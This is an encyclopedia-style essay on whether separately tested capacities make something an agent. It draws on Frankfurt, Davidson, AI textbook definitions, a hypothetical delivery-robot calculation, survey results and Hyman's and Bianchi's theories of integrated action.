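# Whether separate cognitive capacities make an agent: the integration requirement in theories of agency

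## What agents, actions and capacities are

In the philosophy of action, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen in or to. Adult humans are the usual example. Philosophers disagree about whether infants, spiders, companies and computer programs are also agents, because they disagree about what it takes to act. A capacity is an ability that an observer can describe and test by itself, such as perception, memory or planning. Under one proposal, the integration requirement, even a system with many capacities is not an agent unless those capacities work together as one system. Defenders of the requirement disagree about what counts as working together. The requirement matters for machines as well as animals, since computer scientists now call many of their programs agents.

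### Doing, undergoing, and what goes on inside

Much of the field starts from a problem that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt posed in a 1978 paper, "The Problem of Action". Frankfurt wanted to explain the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". In the same sentence, he restated it as a contrast between the bodily movements a person makes and those that occur without his making them. *On Action and Integration* (2025), a paper about the philosopher John Hyman's theory of action, shows that these are two different contrasts.

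Doing something contrasts with undergoing something. When a drop of acid burns a person's skin, or a stranger pushes her, something else acts on her. She is then passive, which is the converse of being active. What a person does also contrasts with what goes on in her parts. Her bone marrow makes blood cells all day, but nobody would list that among the things she did. Since she isn't being acted on either, she is inactive with respect to her marrow rather than passive, meaning only that she is not the one acting.

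The same movement can be something a person does, something that happens in her, or something that happens to her. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares raising a hand to greet someone with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and an ordinary kick with the kick a doctor gets by tapping below the kneecap. The knee reflex is harder to classify. The tap happens to the patient, but a circuit in her own spinal cord produces the kick, so the kick also happens in her.

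Philosophers call a process in a part of a system subpersonal when it is not an action of the whole. Examples include a heartbeat and the early processing of what the eyes take in. Anyone who separates subpersonal processes from actions needs to explain how the work of many parts becomes something the whole does. Some explanations appeal to integration. Hyman, for instance, holds that a person acts when her motor and cognitive systems produce the change together.

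### The standard view: beliefs, desires and intentions

The most widely accepted theory of intentional action goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose papers on the subject are collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus's barber shop because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. The desire sets the end, and the belief identifies the means. Davidson called the two together the primary reason for the action, and held that this reason both makes the action intelligible and causes it.

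Davidson's argument for the addition has been hard to rebut. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that is not why he went. This desire and belief would make the trip just as reasonable, but they don't explain it. For Davidson, the difference is that the wish for a haircut caused Larry to go and the wish for soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he didn't. Some appeal to what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but he would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

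The theory also has to cover the many things people do unintentionally. Suppose someone flips a switch to turn on a light, and the light alerts a burglar she doesn't know about. Davidson counted this as one event under several descriptions. It is an action because it is intentional under at least one of them ("turning on the light"), so she alerted the burglar, though not intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* uses "standard conception" for the view that other actions depend on intentional action, and "standard theory" for the causal account that usually goes with it. On the standard theory, an agent is something organised so that its mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, would cause the right movements in the right way.

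Philosophers later added intentions to the list. A person can spend years wanting clean teeth and believing that she must see a dentist to get them, without intending to go. Davidson first hoped to explain intending in terms of acting with a reason, but he reports in the introduction to his essays that he came to see intending as the basic notion on which the others depend.

The standard theory needs the words "in the right way" because a belief and a desire can cause a movement that is not an action. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. He has the mental states needed for action, and they cause the movement, but he has not acted. Some repairs to the theory require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances.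 A man who was letting go on purpose would have moved his hands differently on a stickier rope, and the unnerved climber would not. Frankfurt focused on what happens during a movement instead of what came before it, and held that a movement is an action when the person guides it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents this idea as an alternative to causal theories altogether. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is. He also conceded that his essay "Agency" asks what relation between a person and an event makes the event an action, but does not give an analysis of that relation. The standard theory is therefore incomplete, because it does not explain how the mental states must be connected with the movement.

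### The definition in artificial intelligence

Computer scientists work with something much thinner. For Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used textbook on AI, an agent is whatever "can be viewed as" picking up information about its surroundings with sensors and changing them with effectors. A person has eyes and ears for sensors and hands and legs for effectors, and a robot has cameras and motors. (In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents* the word is "actuators".)

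Under this definition, a function f: P* → A completely describes an agent, where P* is the set of all possible sequences of inputs, or percepts, and A is the set of available actions. The function gives the agent's action for every sequence of inputs. The later edition gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. An experimenter could in principle work out the function of any such device from outside by trying every sequence of inputs and recording what the device does.

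The function does not determine how an agent works internally. A program that reasons its way to each move in chess and a giant table that lists the moves could have the same function. Russell and Norvig object that the table would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries for chess, that nobody could build it, and that it could not adapt if the environment changed unexpectedly, but they do not object that it fails to be an agent. The machine need not contain goals either, since a designer can apply the measure of success without representing it in the program.

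Wong objects that the 2020 edition of the textbook assumes without argument that artificial systems are agents. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against the 1995 definition. There, Russell and Norvig say they mean the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and they deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They describe a clock as a degenerate agent, one whose action never depends on any percept. In the later edition, they note that a pocket calculator also fits the definition, but that viewing it as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. The phrase "can be viewed as" in the definition lets us describe a system in these terms without establishing whether it acts.

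### A thermostat, a spider and a person

A thermostat has a thermometer for a sensor and a switch on the boiler for an effector. *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli based on the textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. The standard theory excludes them, because a thermostat has no belief that the room is cold and no desire to warm it. Someone could object, following Daniel Dennett, that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields good predictions. Most defenders of the standard theory also require real internal states that represent the world.

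The spider is a harder case. It clearly passes the textbook's test, but on the standard theory its status as an agent depends on whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions. Davidson thought that such attitudes require language, which would leave human beings as the only agents. Frankfurt rejected this conclusion. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, from a lecture course, reconstructs his reasoning. A spider moving its legs is different from its legs merely being moved, and we find the same difference in human lives. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in their case. If the difference is the same in our case, intention cannot explain it there either.

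The argument is valid, but a critic can challenge either of two premises. The first is that spiders lack intentions. *Lecture 12*, from a course on mind and reality, questions this and points to research on spider cognition. The second is that the human contrast and the spider's contrast are the same. A defender of the standard theory can say that it describes intentional agency, one important kind, and leaves room for simpler kinds that need no mental representation. That reply seems right, but if spiders act without intentions, the standard theory no longer answers the general question of what an agent is.

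The definitions agree that the person is an agent but differ over which of her movements are actions. When the doctor taps her knee, an input arrives and a limb moves, and nothing in the textbook's definition distinguishes this from a kick at a football. On the standard theory the two differ completely, because no belief, desire or intention of hers caused the reflex. *Agents and Environments*, part of a different AI textbook, does make a related distinction. It divides an agent into a body and a controller, and notes that a body can carry out some actions without the controller, with human reflexes and a robot's stop button as examples. But this distinction only concerns whether the controller is involved, and the reflex still counts as an action. Neither textbook has a real counterpart to the contrast between what a person does and what happens in her.

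### Capacities, and testing one at a time

The old notion of a power is the closest this literature comes to a general definition of a capacity. In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman distinguishes active powers, which are abilities to cause change, from passive powers, which are liabilities to undergo it. For example, Paul has the active power to melt butter, which has the passive power to melt. The notion fits such cases better than it fits the abilities that matter most for agency, and Hyman himself sets aside the question of whether remembering a date is an action at all. For perception, memory and planning, it is more useful to treat a capacity as a reliable relation between inputs and outputs that an observer can identify without describing the rest of the system.

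A test of a single capacity has to be specially designed, because in practice no capacity works alone. In a common test of short-term memory, a psychologist reads out a list of digits and asks the subject to repeat them. The subject needs hearing, speech and a grasp of the instructions as well as memory. So the psychologist reads slowly and clearly, keeps the instructions the same, and changes only the length of the list. If the subject repeats four digits easily but fails at nine, poor hearing is not a good explanation, and the score is evidence about memory. An optician's chart works on the same principle, using familiar letters and varying only their size.

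With a machine, the tester can go further and give a component its input directly. To test a robot's planner, an engineer can switch off the cameras, type in a correct map of the building, and check the routes the planner produces. The engineer then learns how well the planner works with a correct map, but not how it would work with a map made from the robot's own camera images.

### Agenthood, ownership and responsibility

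Wong separates the problem of agenthood, whether a system can act at all, from the problem of action, whether a particular stretch of behaviour is an exercise of its agency. A patient whose knee jerks in a doctor's surgery is an agent, but the jerk is not her action. Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem of action, because they wrote about healthy adults, whose agenthood nobody seriously doubted. Agenthood cannot be assumed for infants, insects and machines. Wong argues that in these cases the problem of agenthood has to come first, since a system that cannot act has no actions to sort. He adds that nobody can judge agenthood without some idea of which parts of the system's behaviour would count as its actions, so in practice an investigator has to work on both problems together. Integration can matter to either problem. Someone may hold that a disunited system is not an agent, or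 only that a particular movement produced by one part of a system was not the system's own.

Moral responsibility is distinct from agency. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, notes that the researchers often describe agents without presupposing any robust moral responsibility, while philosophers typically understand agents as members of moral and political communities. That description of philosophers fits ethics better than the philosophy of action, where a spider can be a serious candidate for agency. A baby who pulls a cup off a table has done something, but we don't blame her for it. Hyman makes the same point with verbs. A shark can literally kill, but it cannot murder, because murder is wicked or unlawful killing. Responsibility plausibly requires agency and more, such as some understanding of what one is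 doing and why it might be wrong. The integration requirement concerns only agency, so a creature could fully meet it without being a fit target for praise or blame.

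## The argument that separate capacities are not enough

An engineer can test a robot's camera, memory and planner separately, and all three can pass. Some philosophers would deny that this shows the robot is an agent, because the tests don't cover how the parts are joined. This argument can be called the "integration objection", though the name has no settled source and the philosophers who come closest to making the argument put it in other words. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of agency based on a system's internal representations should also require some unity of purpose, which he thinks accounts of AI agency tend to overlook. Hyman, in *On Action and Integration*, also appeals to integration in his account of human action. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, makes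 a related claim about self-consciousness, that a reflective subject needs a unified standpoint from which to judge how things are and to revise its judgements for reasons.

### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A test of a single capacity shows what that capacity can do by itself. A list of such results leaves out how the capacities are joined.
2. Two systems can match on every item of such a list even though the capacities work together in only one of them.
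3. Several capacities belong to a single subject because they work together. Where they do not, one part perceives and another part plans, but nothing does both.
4. An agent is a single subject that uses its own capacities to act.
5. So a system whose capacities do not work together is not an agent. (From 3 and 4.)
6. So a list of separately tested capacities, however long, does not show that a system is an agent. (From 2 and 5.)

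The *list claim* (line 6) is that the capacities on the list are not sufficient for agency. The *necessity claim* (line 5) is the integration requirement. The *ownership claim* (line 3) is that integration makes the capacities belong to one subject.

Someone can accept the list claim but reject the necessity and ownership claims. Suppose a philosopher thinks that nothing is an agent if all its ends come from other people. She accepts the list claim because no test of perception, memory or planning reveals where a system's ends came from. But she may also think that an animal with ends of its own would be an agent even if its memory never influenced its plans, which contradicts the necessity claim. She can also say that the memory and the planning both belong to the animal because they are in the same body, so she does not need the ownership claim to explain this.

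A person can also accept either the necessity claim or the ownership claim without the other. An engineer might insist on integration only because a disjointed machine keeps undoing its own work, and have no view about what makes something a single subject. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists countries among the things that pass Dennett's test of useful prediction. A follower of Dennett could agree that a country's ministries do not work together closely enough to form a single subject, and still call the country an agent. She would be rejecting line 4, which says that every agent is a single subject. The ownership claim does not lead to the necessity claim without line 4, which is not obvious.

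### A delivery robot

The following example is an illustration. Its figures come from arithmetic, and nobody has run it as an experiment.

A robot has one try to deliver a parcel to one of two rooms through one of two doors, which gives it four possible routes. Only one door is open, and only one room needs the parcel. Each door is equally likely to be the open one, each room is equally likely to need the parcel, and the two facts are independent.

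A delivery robot has three modules. A camera module detects which door is open, a memory module stores which room needs the parcel, and a planner computes the route. An engineer tests each module separately. She shows the camera the doors, queries the memory for the room, and types both facts into the planner. Each module scores 100%. She then sends the robot out with different connections between the modules.

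| What the planner receives | Routes it cannot rule out | Successful deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 4 | 25% |
| The open door only | 2 | 50% |
| The right room only | 2 | 50% |
| Both facts | 1 | 100% |

With neither fact, the planner is right a quarter of the time, whether it picks at random or takes the same route every day. If its only input is which door is open, the robot always gets through but goes to the wrong room on half its trips. If its only input is which room to go to, the robot heads for a closed door on half its trips.

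The module scores are the same in every row, so they cannot explain or predict the difference between a robot that delivers every parcel and one that delivers one in four. This is good evidence for line 2.

The example gives much weaker support to the necessity claim. A courier who has lost the address and guesses is still delivering a parcel, though probably to the wrong place. Similarly, the robot that succeeds 25% of the time could be a poor agent rather than no agent.

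A defender of the argument can answer that the courier and the robot differ in what else they can do. When the courier walks past a sign without using it, we still say that she saw it, partly because she could mention it later or remember it on the way back. Nothing that drives the disconnected robot can ever use the camera's output, so it seems more accurate to say that the camera registered the open door than that the robot saw it and drove to the other one. I think this gives the ownership claim some support when the disconnection is complete, but much less when only one link is missing, since the robot that receives information about the door but not the room does use what its camera registers.

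### Judging agency by checklist

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of judging agency by a list of capacities. It surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, mostly about whether AI systems could have experiences. The survey began by randomly assigning each respondent one of three words ("consciousness", "sentience" or "agency") and asking which of eight capacities something must have for the word to apply. The question about agency went to 191 researchers and 270 members of the public.

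| Capacity | AI researchers who said agency requires it | Members of the public who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and awareness | 76% | 74% |
| Motivation and action | 71% | 69% |
| Intelligence | 66% | 66% |
| Self-awareness | 54% | 71% |
| Free will | 50% | 72% |
| Subjective experience | 27% | 45% |
| Valenced experience (such as pleasure or pain) | 25% | 43% |
| Emotions | 23% | 43% |

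The public and the researchers gave almost the same answers about perception, motivation and intelligence. They differed most over free will, which 72% of the public but only half of the researchers considered necessary for agency. Respondents also seem to have distinguished agency from consciousness. Of the researchers who answered about agency, 27% chose subjective experience, compared with 53% of those who answered about consciousness.

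The survey did not directly test whether respondents think integration is important, because its eight options did not include integration, memory or planning. The closest option was self-awareness, defined as being aware of oneself as an individual, and majorities of both groups chose it. The percentages also cover one capacity at a time, so we can learn little from them about the combinations people had in mind. At least 47% of the researchers chose both perception and motivation, because 76% and 71% add up to 147%, but we can't tell what else those people chose. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part.

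The definitions matter more to the argument than the percentages, because two of the most popular items on this checklist already require some capacities to work together. Dreksler and colleagues defined intelligence as being "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments", and the disconnected robot would do badly on that measure, however good its modules were. They defined motivation and action as having desires, preferences and other motivational states and acting on them, so a system whose desires never affected its movements would not qualify.

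### Is a disconnected planner really planning?

One could use the survey's definitions to reply that the integration condition is redundant. Planning means working out how to get from one's current situation to the situation one wants, and a planner that receives no information about the doors or the rooms isn't doing that. If planning requires information from perception and memory, then any system that really has all three capacities has already connected them. Line 2 would then be false, because the disconnected robot would not have the same capacities as the connected one.

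Some well-known definitions of an agent fit this reply. One is Christian List and Philip Pettit's in *Group Agency*, which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*. On their definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and a capacity to process both so that it intervenes when the world fails to match its requirements. A system can have this capacity only if its representations and motivations work together, so List and Pettit don't need a separate integration condition.

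In *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of his paper, Shea makes a similar observation about accounts on which having a goal just is behaving in a certain pattern. A system whose outputs constantly worked against each other would not show the pattern, so these accounts already require some coherence. Shea thinks a separate integration requirement is redundant only on such accounts. If beliefs and goals are instead real states inside the system that do not get their content from the overall pattern of its behaviour, a system can have many of them without their fitting together. Whether the requirement is redundant therefore depends partly on what we take beliefs and goals to be.

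The dispute about planning arises because the word has two senses. In the narrow sense, a planner produces the right route when someone gives it the right facts. The robot's planner can do this on a workbench with the camera switched off, just as a translator in an empty room can still translate. In the wide sense, planning means working out a route from what one has oneself perceived and remembered. The disconnected robot can plan only in the narrow sense.

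In the wide sense, the capacities do include integration. But then an engineer can no longer test planning by typing facts into the planner, and has to test the whole robot instead. So the reply gives us good reason to limit the list claim to capacities that can be tested separately. It also refutes the view that no list of any kind could be sufficient, since a list could include "uses what it sees and remembers when it plans", but it does not help anyone who wants to drop the integration requirement. Anyone who says that planning must be connected to perception and memory has accepted a version of the necessity claim, at least for agents that plan.

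### Does any connection count?

If integration only means that the parts affect each other, requiring it would be trivial, because almost everything has it. The robot's modules might share a battery, so that heavy use of the camera slows down the planner. The robot would then be integrated in this sense, but it would still deliver only a quarter of its parcels.

A better condition is that what one part registers must appropriately affect what another part does. The engineer can test this by closing the open door, opening the other one, and seeing whether the robot changes its route. If it does, and if it also changes its route when she changes the room, the planner is using both facts. Sharing a battery does not meet the condition because the battery carries no information about which door is open.

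This condition is no longer trivial, but it is easy to meet. A thermostat meets it, because a change in temperature affects the switch in the right way. So does a robot whose planner is connected to its other modules only through a person. Suppose the engineer reads the other modules' outputs by radio and types them into the planner. The robot now delivers every parcel and responds correctly when she swaps the doors. But its capacities work together only with her help, and it would be odd to say that her typing had turned the robot into an agent.

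Requiring the connection to be inside the system would rule out the engineer, but we would then need to say where the system ends. It can't simply end at the robot's outer casing, because if a program on a computer in another building replaced the engineer's typing, many people would count the program as part of the robot's control system. People also use things outside their bodies to connect what they learn with what they do. Someone who writes down a room number and reads the note ten minutes later is plainly still the one who makes the delivery.

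The triviality reply therefore fails against the claim that information must flow between the parts in a useful way, because some systems do not meet that condition. But the condition only rules out systems like the disconnected robot. A defender who wants to exclude thermostats has to mean something more demanding by "integration", such as control by the whole system, consistency among its beliefs and aims, a will that is unified over time, or parts that maintain one another. The robot example does not support any of these stronger conditions, so an argument that establishes only the weak condition equivocates if it then uses "integration" to mean one of them.

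### Degrees and thresholds

Integration also comes in degrees. Suppose that the link from the camera works on a fraction *d* of the robot's trips and the link from memory works on a fraction *r*, independently, and that the planner guesses whatever it does not receive. It gets the door right with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, which is (1 + *d*)/2, and it gets the room right with probability (1 + *r*)/2. The chance of a successful delivery is the product:

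(1 + *d*)(1 + *r*)/4

This gives a success rate of 25% when neither link ever works and 100% when both always do. If each link works half the time, the robot succeeds on about 56% of its trips, and if each works nine times out of ten, it succeeds on about 90%. The success rate rises smoothly, so if agency depends on integration, perhaps there is no threshold at which an agent appears.

Several recent accounts of AI treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write about AI systems' capacity to exercise "some degree of agency". Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the surrounding world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. This lets us compare two systems without deciding whether either is an agent. But a profile is a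 kind of list, so it again invites the claim that a list of separate capacities is enough for agency. If each score came from a separate test, two systems could have the same profile but differ in how well their abilities worked together. Scoring goal-directedness by the behaviour of the whole system would avoid this problem, because the score would then implicitly measure integration. Shea makes integration explicit by treating the sophistication of a system's mechanisms for coherence as a separate dimension of agency.

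In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent. They are replying to John Symons and Syed Abumusab, who think it is more fruitful to study agency in dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's main evidence for the difference is that we rely on machines but trust people. On their view, we can let a language model act on its own if it is an agent like us, but we should keep fail-safes in place if it only has agent-like qualities.

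This evidence seems weak to me. Trust also comes in degrees. Parents leave a ten-year-old alone for an hour but not for a week, and hospitals put fail-safes around surgeons, who are certainly agents. The need to decide how to treat a system may give us a reason to draw a line somewhere, but it doesn't show that the line already existed.

Still, the degree reply does not refute the necessity claim. Integration could increase gradually and still have a threshold for agency, though nobody has found one. Even without a threshold, there can be clear cases at the ends, just as a man with no hair is bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. A defender can therefore say that a system with no integration is not an agent, that one with a great deal of it may be, and that there is no fact of the matter about some systems in between. She has to accept that the requirement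 will not sort every system into one of two groups, but she can still claim that better integration makes a system more of an agent if everything else stays the same.

### When well-joined parts are not an agent

The connected robot delivers every parcel, but many philosophers would still deny that it is an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss a more impressive machine, the self-driving laboratory, which combines robotic equipment with an AI system. The AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, and uses the results to propose new ones. The laboratory can run this cycle for long periods without human feedback, and its capacities work together extremely well.

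Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that the laboratory drives itself but don't think this makes it an agent, because humans have prescribed what it does and how. They say the same of a Mars rover. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, they describe agents as entities that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, and what the cat does reflects what it has learned as an individual, but it isn't up to the rover whether to explore.

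The laboratory is a less convincing example than the rover. Its next experiment depends on what it has learned from its own results, so it has something like an individual history. The stronger objection to calling it an agent is that people gave it its goals. In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, an agent forms goals, and its history and surroundings influence both those goals and its actions. But they concede that it isn't up to a cat whether it eats catnip, so having some fixed goals can't be enough to disqualify a system. They need to explain how many of its goals a system must form for itself, and a laboratory that chose its own intermediate goals would be a difficult case.

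Dai reaches a similar verdict by separating two ideas of agency. On the mechanistic view, which she illustrates with List and Pettit's definition, an agent is something that can take action in the world given some information. A robot arm that uses a vision-language model to move a bowl to the sink would qualify. On the volitional view, which she draws from the philosopher Charles Taylor, an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires, and Dai argues that AI systems do not qualify. She is concerned with ethical agency, so her conclusion does not settle whether a robot can act in the minimal way that a spider does. But someone who applied the volitional view to all action would say that connecting the delivery robot's modules made no difference to whether it was an agent. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the other accounts' assumption that agency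 is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, no arrangement of a machine's parts could be sufficient for agency, because agency depends partly on things outside the machine.

None of this contradicts the claim that integration is necessary for agency, because a necessary condition may not be sufficient. A defender of the integration requirement can accept that neither the laboratory nor the connected robot is an agent and say that they lack something else. But she can't infer from the connected robot's success that it is an agent.

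The examples cause her a further problem, though. Suppose that neither the connected robot nor the disconnected one is an agent, because neither has ends of its own. The missing ends would then be enough to explain why the disconnected robot is not an agent, and our reluctance to call it one would be no evidence for the necessity claim. To get such evidence, we need two cases that differ in little besides integration, and at least one of them must clearly be an agent. Machines are poorly suited to this comparison, because people disagree about whether even the best of them are agents. It is better to start with a person or an animal and see whether it stops being an agent when its capacities no longer work together.

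## Integration as control by the whole system

### Hyman's spider and his university

John Hyman starts from creatures that clearly act and asks how the things they do differ from the things their parts do. In his theory, an action is the causing of a change by an agent, but a change counts as the action of a human being as a whole only when it results from the integrated operation of her motor and cognitive systems.

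Hyman defines an agent very broadly, as anything with an active power to bring about some kind of change. Cyanide is therefore an agent because it can poison, and a virus is one because it can infect. On this view, when someone waves, her action is her causing her arm to move, not the arm's movement or the event in her brain that leads to it. The definition does not mention a mind, and it does not separate a person's actions from those of her organs, since a heart also causes change when it pumps blood.

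Unlike many philosophers, Hyman doesn't appeal to intention here, because people do many things without intending to. The philosopher Robin Bianchi examines this part of the theory in *On Action and Integration* and quotes Hyman's examples, which include ducking to avoid a blow, shifting one's weight to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep, and crying out in pain. None of these needs an intention, but they still seem different from a heartbeat.

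Hyman illustrates the difference with a spider. It spins webs, kills prey and chooses a mate, and although it has glands for silk and poison, no gland could do any of these things alone. The spider has to respond to its surroundings, and mostly to moving targets, so its senses and muscles must work together, supported by the metabolism that keeps it alive. Hyman suggests that we attribute the resulting movements to the spider as a whole. Human actions also draw on the systems responsible for our intellectual and emotional lives, so for humans he replaces "sensory" with the wider term "cognitive".

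Hyman thinks institutions are even easier to understand than spiders, because people design them. A university has the power to award degrees. No professor, exam board or administrative office has this power, but the university can exercise it only if they all exercise powers of their own. Hyman calls such a power non-aggregative. A crowd's power to bend a floor, by contrast, is just the sum of its members' weights. He concludes that a complex agent acts through the teamwork of its parts, and that we shouldn't look for one part that acts for the rest, such as the rector of a university or the will of a person.

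In conversation with Bianchi, Hyman explained that systems are functionally integrated when they interact and the function of the interaction is to serve the ends of the whole organism. This definition excludes side effects, such as those of the delivery robot's shared battery. It does not exclude the heartbeat, because the heart and the nerves that regulate it also interact for the good of the whole body. Hyman can exclude the heartbeat only because he requires the motor and cognitive systems in particular to be at work. His theory therefore depends heavily on whether those are the right two systems to require.

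Strictly speaking, Hyman's condition concerns which changes belong to the whole, not whether something is an agent. Cyanide meets his definition of an agent without any integration. But a spider whose senses and muscles never worked together would never do anything as a whole, so it would not be an agent in the sense that interests us when we ask about animals and people.

### Silent calculation and over-attribution

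Bianchi accepts most of this but thinks Hyman has chosen the wrong systems. A person can multiply two numbers in her head, work out that a theory of justice is false, or imagine a sunset, all without moving. These are things she does, so if they do not involve her motor system, Hyman's condition wrongly excludes them.

Some evidence suggests that thinking involves the motor system more often than one would expect. Psychologists have recorded slight contractions in the speech muscles of people who were only imagining speaking, and Parkinson's disease slows imagined movements as well as real ones. Bianchi gives three reasons why this evidence is not enough to defend Hyman's view. First, motor activity might accompany a thought without being part of it. Second, patients with apraxia, a disorder that makes it hard to plan movements and use objects, do not necessarily have trouble with concepts,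 and the idea of a completely paralysed person who can still think is coherent. Third, the studies mostly concern thoughts about movement, whereas no movement corresponds to the meaning of "justice" or "patience".

The example of the paralysed person is weaker than it looks. Hyman's view requires only that the motor system operate, not that the body move, and paralysis can disable the muscles while the motor areas of the brain keep working. Someone thinking about justice may also be talking silently to herself, which could engage the machinery of speech whatever the words mean. But Hyman's view requires something like this to happen in every mental action, and nobody has shown that it does. It would also be strange if a discovery about speech muscles could show that a person who had just solved a sum in her head hadn't done anything.

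Hyman could drop the motor system from the condition for mental actions, so that a mental action would belong to the whole person when it resulted from the integrated operation of her cognitive and metabolic systems. Bianchi objects that this would count far too many processes as actions. When someone looks at a red ball, her visual system combines the colour and the shape into a representation of one object. Cognitive scientists count this process, feature binding, as part of cognition, and it requires considerable cooperation between brain areas, but it isn't something she does. Similarly, if a friend's remark upsets her, her own cognitive system has to interpret the remark and produce the reaction. The amended condition implies that she upset herself, when it seems that her friend upset her.

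Bianchi calls this problem over-attribution, and argues that the original condition has it too. When a snake frightens someone, her cognitive, sensory and motor systems all work together to prepare her body to fight or run, but she doesn't cause her fear in the way that she causes her arm to wave.

Hyman could accept these results, since he wants a broad notion of action. But he also argues for his theory by claiming that it fits our ordinary talk about human agency better than theories that appeal to intention, and each of these results weakens that claim. He has a better answer about being upset than about binding, because he allows that something can be both active and passive with respect to the same change. He could therefore say that the friend and the listener caused the upset together. But a person doesn't, in any ordinary sense, join the colour of a ball to its shape. In feature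 binding, parts of a person work together for the benefit of the whole without the person doing anything.

### The executive system

Bianchi argues that Hyman says which systems must work together but not how. To explain how, Bianchi appeals to the executive system, a set of control processes, many of them unconscious, that regulate both movement and other cognitive processes. Psychologists usually group these processes under three functions. Working memory keeps information active during a task. Inhibition holds back distractions, unwanted thoughts and automatic responses. Cognitive flexibility activates the abilities that a task needs and prepares them to work together.

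The philosopher Denis Buehler illustrates these functions with a person who is looking for a robin. Cognitive flexibility helps to put a visual representation of a robin into working memory, which keeps it there, and this explains why her activity is directed at finding a robin. Cognitive flexibility also activates her eye movements and memories so that both serve the search. She also has to combine information from several senses and keep searching despite distracting sights and noises. The executive system thus explains how her behaviour is directed towards a goal, coordinates her parts, integrates information from different sources, and compensates for interference.

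In *Explicating agency* (2023), Buehler goes beyond describing visual search. He takes up Frankfurt's idea that an agent guides her actions, and tries to explain what guiding is. He argues that human beings have a primitive capacity to guide their visual attention, and that the executive system constitutes this capacity rather than causing it. When the system works in the way just described, the person is guiding her search, just as the flow of a river is nothing more than the movement of its water. The system does not find the robin and then report to her. Guiding attention in this sense does not seem to require language or reflection, and in *Guidance of Visual Attention* Buehler uses the example of a macaque searching bushes.

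Malte Hendrickx makes a stronger claim about agency in general. In a 2023 paper that Bianchi quotes, he finds it "unclear how agency could arise without such integration" by the executive system. The paper's title, "Agentially Controlled Action: Causal, Not Counterfactual", puts him on the causal side of an old dispute about control. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and does nothing to change them, but Frankfurt thought he was still guiding the car because he would step in if it went off course. A causal account has to identify something the driver is already contributing. One answer is that he is using his executive system to keep his destination in mind, watch the road and ignore distractions, though none of this makes the car roll. Someone who holds a causal view must either count the watching as enough for control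 or say that the driver controls only his own attention until he touches the wheel.

Bianchi combines this work with Hyman's theory. On the revised condition, an action belongs to a human being as a whole when it results from her executive system integrating her other subsystems. Mental arithmetic meets the condition whether or not the motor system takes part, because it requires working memory and the suppression of distractions. Lip movements in talking and leg movements in walking also meet it. Feature binding, heartbeats and the knee reflex do not, because they happen without executive control. Bianchi's official formula uses "when", so it gives only a sufficient condition. The condition must also be necessary to deal with over-attribution, and elsewhere Bianchi does say that only actions under this kind of control are attributable to us.

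This might seem to bring intention back under another name, but Bianchi replies that the executive system may help form intentions without its processes being intentions themselves. Hyman also offers a good argument. Even if every human act turned out to be selfish, selfishness wouldn't be what made them acts. Likewise, even if an intention lay behind everything we did, it would not follow that the intention explains why we count as doing it.

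### Blows, habits and plants

The revised condition has to fit the cases that led Hyman to reject intention, such as ducking. Bianchi imagines a boxer avoiding a punch. The boxer's working memory keeps track of the opponent, other executive processes prepare the eyes and muscles, and inhibition shuts out the noise of the crowd and blocks the reflex to close the eyes when something comes towards them. This is convincing for a boxer, who is already prepared for a blow, but Hyman's theory should also cover a man who is daydreaming in a park and ducks when a football flies at his head. He has no opponent in mind and no task for the executive system to organise. Bianchi holds that the executive system also integrates information and activates motor capacities in automatic reactions like this, but the boxing example gives little reason to believe it.

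Habits cause a similar problem, because cognitive scientists often contrast executive processes with automatic ones. If a practised driver changes gear automatically, the gear change might count as a subsystem's action and not hers under the revised condition. Bianchi answers that almost no action is wholly automatic or wholly executive. In skilled action the two kinds of process are closely connected, and executive functions still influence the movement directly. As skill increases, the executive system is freed to deal with strategy, so the driver can think about the route while changing gear.

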